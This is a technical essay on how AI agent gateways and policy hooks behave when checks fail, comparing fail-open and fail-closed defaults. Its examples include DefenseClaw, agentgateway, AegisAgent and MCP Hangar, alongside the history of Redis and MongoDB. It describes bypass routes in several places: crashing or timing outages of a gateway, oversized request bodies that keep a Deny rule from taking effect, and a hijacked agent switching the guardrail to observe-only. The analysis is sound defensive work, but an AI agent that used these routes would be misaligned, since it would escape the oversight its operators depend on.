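DefenseClaw inspects the prompts and tool calls of agents such as OpenClaw and the coding programs Claude Code and Codex. It attaches a small script, called a hook, to the coding program. Before the program runs a tool call, the hook sends the call to the DefenseClaw gateway, a separate process on the same machine, and waits for a decision. If the hook exits with code 2, the program blocks the call.

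Cisco's *Fail modes*, as it stood in May 2026, describes two ways the hook can end up without a decision, with a separate setting for each:

| What goes wrong | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is unreachable or returns a server error (5xx) | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` | Unset: the call goes ahead |
| The gateway returns a client error (4xx), malformed JSON or no action | `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` | "open": the call goes ahead |

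Either way, the hook prints a warning. It also logs unreadable answers to a file.

Even with `hook_fail_mode` set to "closed", the hook lets a call go ahead if the gateway has crashed. To make the hook refuse in that case too, the operator has to set the first variable in the shell that starts the agent.

Cisco allows calls when the gateway is unreachable because a restart would otherwise disable the developer's tool, which it considers worse than "a brief observability gap". That phrase is accurate for operators who use DefenseClaw only to record what agents do, since they lose a few records during a restart, but operators who rely on it to block dangerous calls also lose the blocking.

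Cisco's pages disagree about how to handle unreadable answers. *Defaults* supports "open", arguing that a malformed response shouldn't take the agent down. *Fail modes* says such an answer is probably a misconfiguration, and that "closed" makes it impossible to ignore. The second argument is stronger, because a restart soon ends but a misconfiguration lasts until somebody fixes it. If an operator changed the gateway's token and the hook kept sending the old one, the gateway would presumably answer every request with a 401, which the hook treats as unreadable. Under the default, every tool call would go ahead uninspected until someone read the warnings.

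Cisco calls the open default "conservative", apparently meaning that it is unlikely to interrupt work. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* uses the same word for failing closed. That page describes an integration that connects AI Defense, another Cisco product, to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for filtering model inputs and outputs. By default, the integration blocks content if AI Defense is unreachable or returns a malformed answer, and a single setting controls both cases. If the operator has not supplied the service's key or address, the integration blocks content regardless of that setting.

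### Cisco's recommendations

Cisco recommends different settings for different deployments:

| Deployment | If the answer is unreadable | If the gateway is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Allow | Allow |
| Build server | Allow | Allow |
| Production, one tenant, best effort | Allow | Allow |
| Production, one tenant, strict | Refuse | Allow |
| Regulated, several tenants | Refuse | Refuse |

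Only the settings in the last row fail closed throughout. Cisco warns that an agent with those settings will refuse to run even during a short restart, and tells operators to have someone paged as soon as the gateway goes down. The settings in the "strict" row still allow every call during a crash, so an attacker who can crash the gateway can bypass the policy check.

The first two rows are also debatable. A developer's laptop may hold production credentials, and the agent on it reads web pages and code that outsiders wrote. If that agent has a shell and runs under the same user account as the gateway, it may be able to stop the gateway. DefenseClaw would inspect the stop command first, so whether this worked would depend on whether its rules flagged the command as dangerous.

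The same crash affects OpenClaw differently. A DefenseClaw plugin redirects OpenClaw's requests to its model provider through a proxy in the gateway process. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, those requests can't reach the proxy until the gateway restarts. If an operator runs both agents, OpenClaw could therefore stop while Claude Code continues without inspection.

If someone loads a policy file that doesn't compile, DefenseClaw rejects it and keeps enforcing the previous policy. As long as that policy is still acceptable, this is better than failing open or refusing everything, because work continues and some rules still apply.

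### The old setting and the missing token

DefenseClaw's configuration also contains two older fields, `claude_code.fail_mode` and `codex.fail_mode`. Operators can change them in the editor, but the hooks never read them. Their old default was "closed", and Cisco preserved it for existing installations. An operator could see "closed" beside Claude Code and conclude that its hook refuses calls when something breaks, even though `hook_fail_mode` is still "open". Cisco says the editor labels the old fields, and it calls them a "foot-gun" in its documentation. Removing them from the editor would be safer. An operator can check what the hook does by stopping the gateway on a test machine and asking the agent for a harmless tool call.

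DefenseClaw also has the missing-credential problem. According to a June 2026 copy of Cisco's *Authentication*, if the operator hasn't set a gateway token, the proxy admits any request from a loopback address so that first-time local setups keep working. In February, OpenClaw stopped assuming that local programs were safe and began to require a token from them too.

DefenseClaw's management interface also skips the token check when no token is set. A caller can use that interface to switch the guardrail from blocking calls to only observing them. A separate guard requires a particular header and refuses requests from outside web pages, but a local program can supply the header. On an installation without a token, a hijacked agent with shell access could perhaps turn off the blocking meant to restrain it.

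### agentgateway: a Deny rule that cannot be evaluated

Agentgateway's operators write each rule as a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for tests such as "the path starts with /admin". A condition can fail to evaluate, for example because it refers to a field that the request doesn't have. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* explains that the gateway then treats the condition as false, with different results for its three kinds of rule:

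| Rule | Condition true | Condition false | Condition cannot be evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refuse | No effect | No effect |
| Require | No effect | Refuse | Refuse |
| Allow | Allow, unless another rule refuses | No effect | No effect |

An Allow rule with an error usually leads to a refusal, because a gateway with at least one Allow rule refuses any request that matches none of them. But if another Allow rule matches, the request goes through. Only a Require rule guarantees a refusal when it has an error.

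Suppose a company wants to admit only engineers, whose signed tokens contain a group field with the value "eng". An administrator could write the rule in two ways:

```text
open:    deny     if  jwt.group != "eng"
closed:  require      jwt.group == "eng"
```

The Deny and Require rules give the same result for every token that has a group. If a contractor presents a valid token with no group field, agentgateway can't evaluate either rule's condition. Under the Require rule, it rejects the request. The Deny rule has no effect, so the contractor gets in unless another rule blocks the request.

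Checking the token's signature doesn't help, because the contractor's token is genuine. agentgateway's *Authorization* page uses a similar example and advises against Deny for most purposes. It says administrators who must use Deny should test something every request has, such as the path.

The same page describes another mistake, in which an administrator writes rules about tokens but forgets to configure token authentication. Conditions that mention token fields then can't match, because those fields don't exist. With Allow or Require rules, the gateway refuses everyone and users soon notice, but with only Deny rules it would refuse nobody. In either case, agentgateway still reports the policy as accepted and attached.

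SecureAuth, an identity company, made the opposite choice for its own agent gateway. According to SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, a deny rule with a broken condition still denies and a broken allow rule is skipped, so an error never grants access. However, a typo in one deny rule could block legitimate calls to every tool the rule covers. SecureAuth also denies any call that no rule matches, but it gives each new organization a starting rule that allows everything. Until an administrator edits or deletes that rule, a new installation allows calls by default.

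### A request too large to inspect

An attacker may be able to cause the evaluation error. To inspect the body of a request, a gateway has to hold it in memory, and agentgateway by default holds at most 2 MiB for general traffic. Guan examined what happens to larger requests. Suppose a Deny rule refuses any request whose body contains a forbidden value, and a caller sends 3 MiB with that value near the end. Before version 1.4.0, the gateway handled it like this:

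1. It gave the rule the first 2 MiB, with no sign that anything was missing.
2. The rule didn't find the value, so it didn't refuse.
3. The gateway forwarded all 3 MiB, and the server behind it read the forbidden value.

Since 1.4.0, agentgateway makes the body available to a rule only if it has the whole body. Otherwise the condition fails to evaluate. That fixes the false impression of a complete check, but a Deny rule that can't be evaluated doesn't refuse, so the gateway still forwards this request. An operator has to rewrite the rule as well as upgrade:

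| Rule | Before 1.4.0 | Version 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny if the body contains the value | Forwarded | Forwarded |
| Require that the body does not contain the value | Forwarded | Refused |

Guan demonstrated the old Deny behavior, and the Require results follow from the documented error handling. The Require rule also refuses harmless large requests. An operator can raise the limit, but then each large request uses more of the gateway's memory.

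Version 1.4.0 also added a field, bodyPrefix, that always contains at least the start of the body. It suits a rule that needs only the first few bytes, such as one that checks a file's type. A rule that searches bodyPrefix for a forbidden value would bring back the old problem.

According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.6 rejects MCP requests over the size limit with a 413 error. The outcome for those requests no longer depends on whether the operator wrote Deny or Require.

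Agentgateway 1.6 also changed a default from open to closed. The gateway can send a model's streamed reply to an outside service for checking. In version 1.5, the reply continued if that service failed. Version 1.6 rejects the content unless the operator sets `failureMode: failOpen`. The release notes list this under "Other behavior changes", below a long list of breaking changes, so an operator who reads only the breaking changes may first learn of it when the checking service goes down. In describing its own default policies, Cisco says it would rather have operators opt into stricter behavior than have an upgrade start blocking their traffic.

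### Correct rules applied to the wrong connection

The session fault described earlier, in which agentgateway applied one route's policy to another route's connection, looked like this in outline:

```text
open:    session = sessions[session_id]
         apply the policy of the current route
         send the call over the session's connection

closed:  session = sessions[session_id]
         if the session belongs to another backend: refuse(request)
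         apply the policy of the current route
         send the call over the session's connection
```

Changing how the gateway handles errors would not have prevented this, because no check failed. The gateway correctly evaluated the current route's policy as "allow", but then used a connection that this result didn't apply to.

The project's advisory, GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10. It affects installations that use MCP sessions and have several backends on different routes, so a gateway with a single MCP server is not exposed. agentgateway (2026) released the fixed version on July 27, a day before the MCP revision that removes protocol sessions. Gateways that still serve older clients need the fix.

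An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-29791, also made agentgateway send something different from what the operator intended. The gateway can turn a tool call into an ordinary web request, and before version 0.12.0 a caller's arguments could end up in other parts of that request, such as its path or headers. Guan reports that the researcher known as spacewander found the same weakness in three other gateways, including LiteLLM.

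### The case for failing open

In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), agents handle airline bookings in a benchmark with no attacker. Small checking programs, which the paper calls gates, catch ordinary mistakes, such as canceling a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. If a gate crashes, the call proceeds, and the agent is no worse off than it would be without gates.

With four of the gates, the small model gpt-4o-mini completed 42.0% of its runs successfully, up from 29.6%. But the gates varied greatly in quality. One refused 161 calls and was right every time, while only 5% of another's refusals were correct. Failing open doesn't prevent those wrong refusals, because the gate was running normally when it made them. An operator who wants to protect legitimate work should therefore measure how often a working check is wrong before worrying about crashes.

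Unratified (2026), a blog, argues that hooks that fail closed when a service is only partly available give users an incentive to bypass them. It proposes wrapping the hook in a script of about 50 lines that applies a chosen fallback to each kind of failure and always passes on a real detection. The incentive is plausible, particularly on a developer's own laptop, where the person whose work has stopped can also remove the hook, but the post doesn't establish how often users bypass hooks.

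### The case for failing closed, with exceptions for low risk

The authorization gateway AegisAgent refuses a call if the agent or tool is unknown or a component is unreachable, according to its decision record *ADR-0005* (2026). The developers considered letting calls through during an outage and alerting someone afterwards, but rejected this because an attacker who could cause an outage, or wait for one, would get unchecked execution when it was most useful to them.

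According to the record, refusing reduces availability, so timeouts, retries and other reliability work matter more for such a gateway than for an ordinary web service. To limit this effect, the refusal rule applies to actions that change something or carry high risk, while low-risk reads may continue.

How far reads continue depends on what has broken. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* lists the outcome for each component:

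| What fails | Actions that change something or carry high risk | Low-risk reads |
|---|---|---|
| The queue of security events is full | Refused | Evaluated as usual |
| The database returns an error during a decision | Refused | Refused |
| The agent can't reach the gateway | Refused | Refused |
| The policy file can't be read at startup | Gateway doesn't start | Gateway doesn't start |

The third row is stricter than the design record, which mentions refusing only changes and high-risk actions when the gateway is unreachable. The guide's reason is that the agent's software can't verify that the gateway approved the action. Exempting low-risk calls may also be impractical, because if only the gateway has the risk ratings, the agent's software can't identify those calls when the gateway is down. To keep reads working during a full outage, a design has to store the ratings on the agent's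 side, where a hijacked agent might alter them.

In the first row, AegisAgent checks for space in the gateway's event queue before it allows a change. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the queue with harmless events and then act without raising an alert. A flood can still stop legitimate changes, though the gateway's rate limits make one harder to produce.

Grading calls by risk fits the problem better than Cisco's grading by deployment, because one laptop may run both harmless and dangerous calls, but it requires accurate ratings. OpenClaw's config.get changed nothing, yet it was the most damaging call on an open dashboard because it returned every stored key. AegisAgent's exception covers only reads that are also low-risk, and an operator who rated all reads low-risk would lose that protection.

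### What an outage costs

Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 calls a day, 1 call in 1,000 is bad and should be blocked, and the checker is down 0.1% of the time. The gateway then handles 3.65 million calls a year, of which 3,650 arrive while the checker is down. If bad calls are no more likely during an outage than at other times, 3.65 of those 3,650 are bad.

To estimate the effect of grading calls by risk, we also assume that low-risk reads make up 80% of all calls but only 20% of the bad ones, and that these reads can continue during the outage.

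| Rule during an outage | Calls stopped per year | Bad calls passed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 0 | 3.65 |
| Fail closed | 3,650 | 0 |
| Fail closed except for low-risk reads | 730 | 0.73 |

Failing closed stops about 999 good calls for each bad one, so it is worthwhile if a bad call does more than 999 times the harm of stopping a good one. If a stopped call wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, the threshold is about $500 per bad call. A deleted customer database costs far more, and a wrongly edited help page probably costs less. With the exception for low-risk reads, the gateway stops only about 249 good calls for each bad one.

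If a fraction *p* of calls are bad, failing closed stops (1 − *p*)/*p* good calls for each bad one, regardless of the number of calls or the amount of downtime. A more reliable checker reduces the good calls blocked by failing closed and the bad calls let through by failing open in the same proportion. A higher share of bad calls lowers the ratio. If 1 in 20 calls is bad, the gateway stops only 19 good calls for each bad one.

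A yearly average doesn't show how the stopped calls are distributed. A downtime of 0.1% is just under nine hours a year, and a single three-hour outage would stop about 1,250 calls in a row. Some of those calls can be retried later with little harm, such as those from a program that compiles a nightly digest, but others are urgent, such as a call that halts a runaway job.

The figures also support Unratified's point about bypassing. If an operator annoyed by a long outage switches the checks off for one day, about 10 bad calls pass, which is more than failing open would have let through in two and a half years. An operator who chooses to fail closed therefore needs an approved way to keep urgent work going, or people may bypass the checks.

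### When the attacker causes the outage

So far the calculation has assumed that outages are independent of attacks. That is reasonable for a model's accidental mistakes, which don't depend on whether the checker is running. But an attacker has a reason to crash the checker, overload it or wait for it to restart, and send the bad call while it is unavailable.

Suppose total downtime stays the same, but attackers who can time their calls this way send 1% of the year's 3,650 bad calls. Under a fail-open rule, all 36.5 of those calls would pass, along with about 3.6 of the rest, raising the total from 3.65 to about 40. Failing closed would then stop only about 91 good calls for each bad one. If attackers could time every bad call, all 3,650 would pass, even though the checker worked 99.9% of the time.

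Failing closed still lets such an attacker stop everyone's work, but an operator notices that quickly. When a gateway fails open, a call that passes during a short outage may leave only a warning in a log. Operators who fail open should at least record every call that went ahead without a policy decision and review those calls once the checker recovers.

Downtime figures can also miss failures an attacker causes. Guan's oversized request made the Deny rule fail on that one request, while agentgateway kept running normally for everyone else. The caller could repeat this at will, and the gateway's measured availability would still have been 100%.

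## MCP Hangar and Bernstein: a warning at startup or a refusal to start

When a gateway starts, it can check its listening address and whether anyone has set a credential. If the combination is unsafe, it can start silently, start with a warning, generate a credential, or refuse to start until the operator explicitly makes an exception. PraisonAI's legacy server started silently, and both PraisonAI and OpenClaw later began generating tokens. Other projects use warnings or refusals.

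### Dispatch and Bernstein: a warning, then business as usual

Dispatch is a task board from which AI agents pick up work on GitHub. misospace's *Dispatch* (2026), a May listing that includes the README, describes it as internal-only. The project was then about ten days old and had one GitHub star.

Operators can turn off authentication in Dispatch with `DISPATCH_AUTH_MODE=disabled`. Pull request 349 documents this setting and adds a log warning that the instance must be bound to localhost only, but the server still starts. The container's startup script writes the warning, so someone who runs the program without the container won't see it.

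The pull request also makes the health endpoint report the authentication mode. This may help more than the warning, because a monitoring program can check the endpoint every minute and alert someone if authentication is off. But a monitor that checks only for a successful response would not detect this, and anyone who can reach the endpoint can also learn that authentication is off.

Bernstein runs teams of coding agents. A manager agent splits a goal into tasks and registers them with a task server, which listens on 127.0.0.1 by default. According to Bernstein's *Security and Identity*, the server requires authentication unless the operator sets `BERNSTEIN_AUTH_DISABLED=1` or puts `auth.enabled: false` in the configuration file. Bernstein's *Troubleshooting* gives the resulting warning as "SECURITY: Bernstein auth is DISABLED - every request is accepted without a Bearer token". The message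 also warns against using this configuration on a network-exposed host, but the documentation describes no check to prevent this.

Bernstein protects its server by default. It generates a signing secret on the first run and issues a token to each agent, so the operator doesn't have to handle a credential. If the operator turns authentication off, Bernstein gives one warning per process. Bernstein's *Manager → task server authentication* lists "Auth accidentally left disabled" as a problem operators may run into, and names a leftover line in a .env file (a file of environment settings) as one cause.

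The same page describes a failure that might lead someone to opt out. If the manager doesn't receive its token, the server returns a 401 and the manager creates no tasks. The operator sees an agent that is running but getting nothing done, until a watchdog kills the server after 60 seconds. Turning authentication off would let the manager create tasks, but the operator could easily forget to turn it back on. Bernstein recommends setting a fixed token as a temporary workaround instead.

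Opting out of authentication can do harm even on a loopback address. Bernstein normally stops an agent from changing other agents' tasks. With authentication off, the server accepts every request, so a hijacked agent could interfere with the others' work.

### MCP Hangar: exit code 1

MCP Hangar refuses to start if it would listen beyond the local machine without authentication. According to a May 2026 copy of its *CLI Reference*, HTTP mode listens on 0.0.0.0 by default. Authentication is also off by default, so the program should refuse to start if an operator turns on HTTP mode and changes nothing else. According to MCP Hangar's April audit, the program exited with code 1 in a test of this kind of start.

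The operator can then configure authentication, listen on 127.0.0.1, or pass the flag `--unsafe-no-auth`. The *mcp-hangar* README suggests the flag only for a quick demo. The CLI reference from May doesn't list it.

| Program and setting | At startup | What an operator who reads no logs ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, `DISPATCH_AUTH_MODE=disabled` | Logs a caution and starts | A server without authentication |
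| Bernstein, nothing set | Starts with authentication on | A protected server |
| Bernstein, `BERNSTEIN_AUTH_DISABLED=1` | Logs one warning and starts | A server open to any program that can reach it |
| MCP Hangar in HTTP mode, nothing else set | Exits with code 1 | No server |
| MCP Hangar in HTTP mode, `--unsafe-no-auth` | Starts | A server open on all interfaces |

The refusal works without anyone reading a log, since the operator notices as soon as a client can't connect. But MCP Hangar also uses exit code 1 for invalid input, missing files and denied permissions, so a supervising program can't distinguish an unsafe configuration from a misspelled file name by the exit code.

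MCP Hangar is less strict over stdio, where the program that launched the gateway has no way to send a credential. Unless the operator enables authentication or a mode called `front_door`, the gateway allows every management tool and only notes this in the startup log, according to another copy of the project's README.

Other projects have also switched to refusing to start. OSV's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026) describes mcp-router, whose command-line program listened on all interfaces and required a token only if the operator asked for one. From version 0.6.3 on, it listens on the loopback address by default and refuses to start on any other address without a token.

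PraisonAI generates one of its credentials if the server listens on loopback, but requires the operator to supply it for an external address. Its web interface still uses "admin" as both the default username and the default password, but an operator must set `PRAISONAI_ALLOW_DEFAULT_CREDS` to use them on an external address.

### Do warnings change what people do?

The studies below followed developers and students writing code. None tested server startup logs or observed administrators, so they give only indirect evidence about Dispatch and Bernstein.

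The most encouraging result comes from an online experiment with 53 participants, reported by Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018). It tested a Python cryptography library that displayed advice when someone's code used it insecurely, and 73% of the participants who received the advice fixed their code. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) adds that the advice included a hint on how to suppress the warning and did not make the library seem easier to use.

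Even under these conditions, about a quarter of the participants who saw the advice left their code insecure. They could also act on it more easily than most operators can act on a startup warning, because it appeared while they were working on the code it concerned. A startup warning appears when the operator has finished configuring the server and wants to use it, so the 73% figure is probably too high for startup warnings.

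People may also see a warning and misjudge it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites research by Johnson and colleagues in which developers misinterpreted warnings from code-checking tools or lacked the context to judge their severity. A warning can supply some of that context by describing the consequence. For example, Vite, a web development tool, warns in *DTK0008* that any browser can connect and "access your server and filesystem", which is more informative than "authentication disabled".

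A clear instruction doesn't guarantee secure work either. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) examined how people write code that stores passwords. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), the study had 20 students, half of whom were explicitly told to store the passwords securely. The 2017 paper reports that most participants, including those given that instruction, concentrated on getting the program to work and added security as an afterthought.

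Documentation can help if it contains specific instructions. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* summarizes another experiment by Gorski and colleagues, in which nobody using the standard documentation implemented a security feature correctly. Adding code comments or a section about the feature significantly improved the results. The participants were students with little programming experience. They also had a reason to open the documentation, whereas someone whose Dispatch server already works may not.

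Research also suggests that people forget to remove temporary exceptions. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) describes a study by Fahl and colleagues in which developers turned off parts of TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, during testing and forgot to turn them back on for production. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) lists test configurations left uncorrected among the common findings of such research.

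The TLS research also shows how a refusal can backfire. When TLS errors broke their programs, developers could find instructions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow for disabling the protection to clear the error. An operator who searches for MCP Hangar's refusal could likewise find `--unsafe-no-auth`.

However, a follow-up to the password study found that copying and pasting improved security, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. A refusal should therefore include a safe command that the operator can copy. OpenClaw refuses to listen beyond loopback without authentication, and CoClaw's *Gateway won't start*, a third-party guide to this refusal, tells readers to set a token and restart.

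On balance, refusing to start is the better choice for an exposed gateway, because an operator can miss a warning but has to override a refusal deliberately. It is unknown how often operators simply add the override.

### Why containers weaken both measures

A startup check usually treats a loopback address as safe and every other address as exposed. This distinction is unreliable in a container, where the gateway often has to listen on all interfaces to receive any outside traffic. Whether anyone else can reach it depends on which ports the operator has published and which networks the container belongs to, and the gateway can't detect most of this.

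| Installation | Gateway listens on | Who can reach it | Check without a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a laptop | 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the laptop | Starts |
| Program behind a public reverse proxy on the same machine | 127.0.0.1 | The internet, through the proxy | Starts |
| Container with its port published only to the host's loopback address | 0.0.0.0 | Programs on the host and neighboring containers | Refuses |
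| Container with its port published on all interfaces | 0.0.0.0 | Anyone who can reach the host | Refuses |

The check gives the wrong result in the second row, the arrangement that exposed OpenClaw's dashboards in January. In the third row, it may block a developer whose gateway is reachable only from their own machine, which gives them some reason to use the override. If a colleague later copies the container settings to a server and publishes the port more widely, the installation moves to the fourth row, but the override still disables the refusal.

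Dispatch's caution is also hard to follow in a container. If the operator binds the server itself to localhost, traffic through the published port won't reach it. The operator needs to publish the port only on the host's loopback address instead. The README's example command uses `-p 3000:3000`, which by default publishes the port on all of the host's interfaces.

A host firewall may not correct the mistake. According to OpenClaw's documentation, traffic to published ports goes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so blocking the port only in the firewall's ordinary rules for incoming traffic may leave it open. The documentation tells operators to add rules to the DOCKER-USER chain instead.

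Startup warnings are easy to miss because nobody watches a container start. Its output goes to a log file or a central log store, where a line printed once at startup may be weeks old and buried under thousands of others. Logs can also expose generated credentials. If the gateway prints a token to the terminal, as PraisonAI's deploy command does, anyone with access to the container's logs can read it.

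A refusal to start is more visible than a warning, but it can look like an ordinary crash. CoClaw describes an OpenClaw service that repeatedly restarts or crashes, with the explanation in the log. Someone under pressure to restore the service may apply the first fix that works.

An override in a shared file becomes the default for everyone who uses that file. Suppose a developer adds `--unsafe-no-auth` to a team's container configuration for a demonstration, and five colleagues then copy the file. None of them has decided to run without authentication, and none will see the refusal to start.

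Sample files can have the same effect without anyone on the team making an exception. IBM's *Configuration Reference* says the example environment file for its MCP gateway deliberately differs from the defaults in the code, to provide a working development setup. The file sets the address to 0.0.0.0 and enables the administrative dashboard and the API behind it. An operator who copies the file to production gets those settings too, though this alone doesn't turn authentication off.

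Some overrides are part of normal use. Zscaler's *TLS and Hardening* describes an MCP server that requires encryption on any address beyond the local machine. If a proxy in front of the server already handles encryption, the operator can reasonably set `ZSCALER_MCP_ALLOW_HTTP=true`, but the server would accept the same setting without a proxy.

Developers can make overrides harder to spread. OpenClaw accepts one of its exceptions, for unencrypted connections to certain private hosts, only as an environment variable, not in its configuration file. This helps only a little, because a container configuration can still set environment variables. An override with an expiry date would do more, because it would not work in a copy that a colleague started after that date. However, a service that still needed the exception would also fail to restart.

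OpenClaw also puts "dangerously" in the names of many risky settings, and its security audit command reports known dangerous ones that are switched on. If an operator suppresses findings, the audit reports that suppressions are active. This makes an inherited exception easier to find if someone runs the audit.

### A startup check in outline

The following check combines these measures. STOP means the gateway prints the reason and a safe fix, then exits. WARN means it starts, logs the problem and reports it through an endpoint that a monitoring program can read.

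```text
startup_check(config):

    # bind address
    if the address does not parse:                      STOP
    exposed = the address is not loopback

    # credential
    if a credential exists but authentication is off:   STOP
    if no credential exists:
        if not exposed:                  generate one and WARN
        else if a dated override is still valid:        WARN
        else:                                           STOP

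    # known example secrets
    if the credential is blank, "null", "undefined"
       or on the list of published examples:            STOP
    if the credential has fewer than 24 characters:     WARN

    # trusted proxies
    if the gateway accepts identity headers:
        if the list of trusted proxies is empty:        STOP
        if the list covers every address:               STOP
        if the list contains a range of addresses:      WARN

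    # policy file
    if the file is missing or does not parse:           STOP
    if its default decision is ALLOW:                   WARN
```

The check blocks startup when a setting defeats its own purpose or would let a stranger in. It only warns when an operator might have a good reason for the setting, such as using a gateway only to record calls, with a policy that allows everything by default. The 24-character threshold comes from OpenClaw's audit command, which warns about shorter tokens and passwords.

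Example secrets stop the gateway from starting, even on loopback, because a configuration first used on a laptop may later move to a server. An empty proxy list also stops it from starting. OpenClaw would otherwise refuse every request, and stopping at startup lets the operator learn the reason then.

The change *config: require token for public HTTP* adds the first part to another MCP server in a function of about 15 lines. The function returns an error if the address doesn't parse, accepts any loopback address, and otherwise requires a token. But it accepts any non-empty token, so a published example such as sk-1234 would pass.

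A startup check also has to use the same settings as the code that handles requests. SecureLayer7's *Clauster* describes a dashboard in which the two disagreed:

```text
open:    at startup:    if password_required is on: start
         each request:  if auth.enabled is off: admit(request)

closed:  at startup:    if exposed and auth.enabled is off: refuse to start
         each request:  if auth.enabled is off: admit(request)
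```

In Clauster, an operator could turn on `password_required`, set a password and pass the startup check. But `auth.enabled` was off by default, so the dashboard admitted every request without checking the password. The Docker image listened on 0.0.0.0. Because the program had checked the configuration and started normally, the operator had reason to think the dashboard was protected. Clauster now refuses to start on an exposed address with a password it would not enforce, but operators can still explicitly choose to run without authentication.

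Boomi documents a similar pair of settings for its MCP gateway. The operator can set a shared key, but it has no effect unless `auth.enabled` is also on in a separate file. The check for a credential that is set while authentication is off would catch this.

Printing the final settings can also reveal such conflicts. At startup, Zscaler's server combines all the configuration sources, then logs the address, whether encryption is on and which authentication method applies. An operator who thought a password was active could check this, but only by reading the log.

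A settings check would not have caught the fault in PraisonAI's "serve agents" command, which accepted a key and never used it. To catch that kind of fault, the gateway could send itself a harmless request without a credential before it opens its port to anyone else, and exit if the request succeeds. The test request must go through the same code as an outside caller's request. If the gateway exempts local connections from authentication, a test request over loopback would succeed whether or not the gateway was safe.

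## Redis, MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Ray: why software ships open and what changing the default did

Developers of databases and cluster software had to choose between open and closed defaults long before developers of agent gateways did. Redis, MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Ray originally admitted anyone who could reach them, at least in their free versions. All four projects later changed their approach, and their maintainers publicly explained why they had shipped the software open.

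### Redis: an error message for outsiders

Redis is an in-memory database that many web applications use as a cache. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, summed up its security model in a November 2015 post: letting untrusted clients reach Redis is "totally insecure", and operators have to protect it themselves. He said 99.99% of uses were in closed environments and didn't think the remaining 0.01% justified the added complexity. He gave no source for these figures, so they are probably guesses.

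Sanfilippo also acknowledged that many Redis servers were exposed to the internet by accident, because nobody had set up a firewall, set a password or bound the server to a loopback address. To show the danger, he broke into his own laptop through its unprotected Redis server. The server let any client change where it saved its data, so an outsider could write a file to the machine and then use that file to log in.

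After the post appeared, attackers compromised several Redis servers, and Sanfilippo changed the published commands to make them harder to copy. In *3 Critical Points about Security*, a post on Redis's company blog, Haber (2015) agreed that the demonstration had probably prompted the breaches but argued that the underlying weakness was much older.

Sanfilippo had already tried a milder change, shipping newer versions with a sample configuration file that set Redis to listen only on the loopback address. Without a configuration file, the server still listened on all interfaces, because he didn't want to annoy developers. He expected the sample file to have little effect, since an operator whose other machines couldn't connect would delete that setting and restart.

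The stronger measure was protected mode. According to Redis's security documentation, it has been part of the software since version 3.2.0. In outline:

```text
before: if no password is set: admit(request)

after:  if no password is set
           and the operator has not chosen an address
           and the caller's address is not loopback:
               refuse(request) and explain how to configure Redis
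        else if no password is set: admit(request)
```

A developer working on one machine notices no difference. An operator who connects from another machine gets an error that explains the problem and how to fix it. Deleting the line from the sample file no longer helps, because that leaves the server with no password and no chosen address, and in that state it refuses connections from other machines.

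An operator can still turn protected mode off or explicitly set Redis to listen on all interfaces. Protected mode also trusts loopback connections, so a program on the same machine that forwards outside traffic could let strangers in, as happened with OpenClaw's dashboard.

Sources disagree about which version introduced protected mode. A copy of Redis's release notes lists it just above the entry for version 3.0.6, dated December 18, 2015, which suggests that a later 3.0 release had it. Trend Micro's *More Than 8,000 Unsecured Redis Instances Found in the Cloud* gives version 4.0, citing Redis. An operator can check whether an old server has protected mode by connecting from another machine without a password.

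### MongoDB: a safer address, still no password

MongoDB stores records as documents instead of rows in a table. In 2012 the security researcher Roman Shtylman pointed out that a default installation accepted connections from outside. Vijayan (2015), in an article for IBM, quotes Shtylman's view that software should be locked down as far as possible and exposed only if the user asks.

MongoDB changed its default in two stages. According to its release notes, the official RPM and DEB packages for the main Linux families listened only on localhost from version 2.6. Other installations, such as those unpacked from an archive, kept the old default until version 3.6 in late 2017.

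Between the two stages, in January 2017, attackers were wiping open MongoDB databases and leaving notes that demanded payment. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) describes the potential victims as people who had connected production databases directly to the internet without authentication. It attributes this exposure to default settings that made the software easy to try on a workstation but exposed real data if people deployed it the same way on a server.

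That explanation fits many MongoDB installations, but the official Linux packages had listened only locally by default since version 2.6. A victim could have been running an older version or a copy installed another way, or have deliberately opened the database to the network. Rapid7's account doesn't show how many victims fell into each group, so the attacks are weaker evidence about the default than they appear.

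According to MongoDB's ticket for the 3.6 change, listening on localhost would let people use small deployments and test environments without exposing them to the internet. Clients on other machines would see errors such as "Connection refused". Operators who needed outside connections could turn on the `bindIpAll` setting, but were told to go through the security checklist first.

MongoDB 3.6 changed the default address but didn't require a password. After an upgrade, clients on other machines would stop connecting, and operators would look up how to restore access. According to a MongoDB documentation ticket, the release notes explained how to open the network again without warning readers to enable authentication first. An operator who followed those instructions could end up with the same open database as before.

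### Elasticsearch: from a paid feature to a default

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies often use to store logs and customer records. Its developer, Elastic, originally sold password authentication as part of a paid subscription. In May 2019 Elastic made basic security features free, but left them off by default for free users. Operators still had to know that the features existed and turn them on.

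Elasticsearch 8.0, released in February 2022, turned security on by default. The notes for an early test version, 8.0.0-alpha2, list the change as setting `xpack.security.enabled` to true "for all licenses", which implies that the default had previously depended on the license. The same test version began generating a password for the built-in `elastic` user and printing it at startup. PraisonAI and OpenClaw adopted much the same arrangement for their tokens in 2026.

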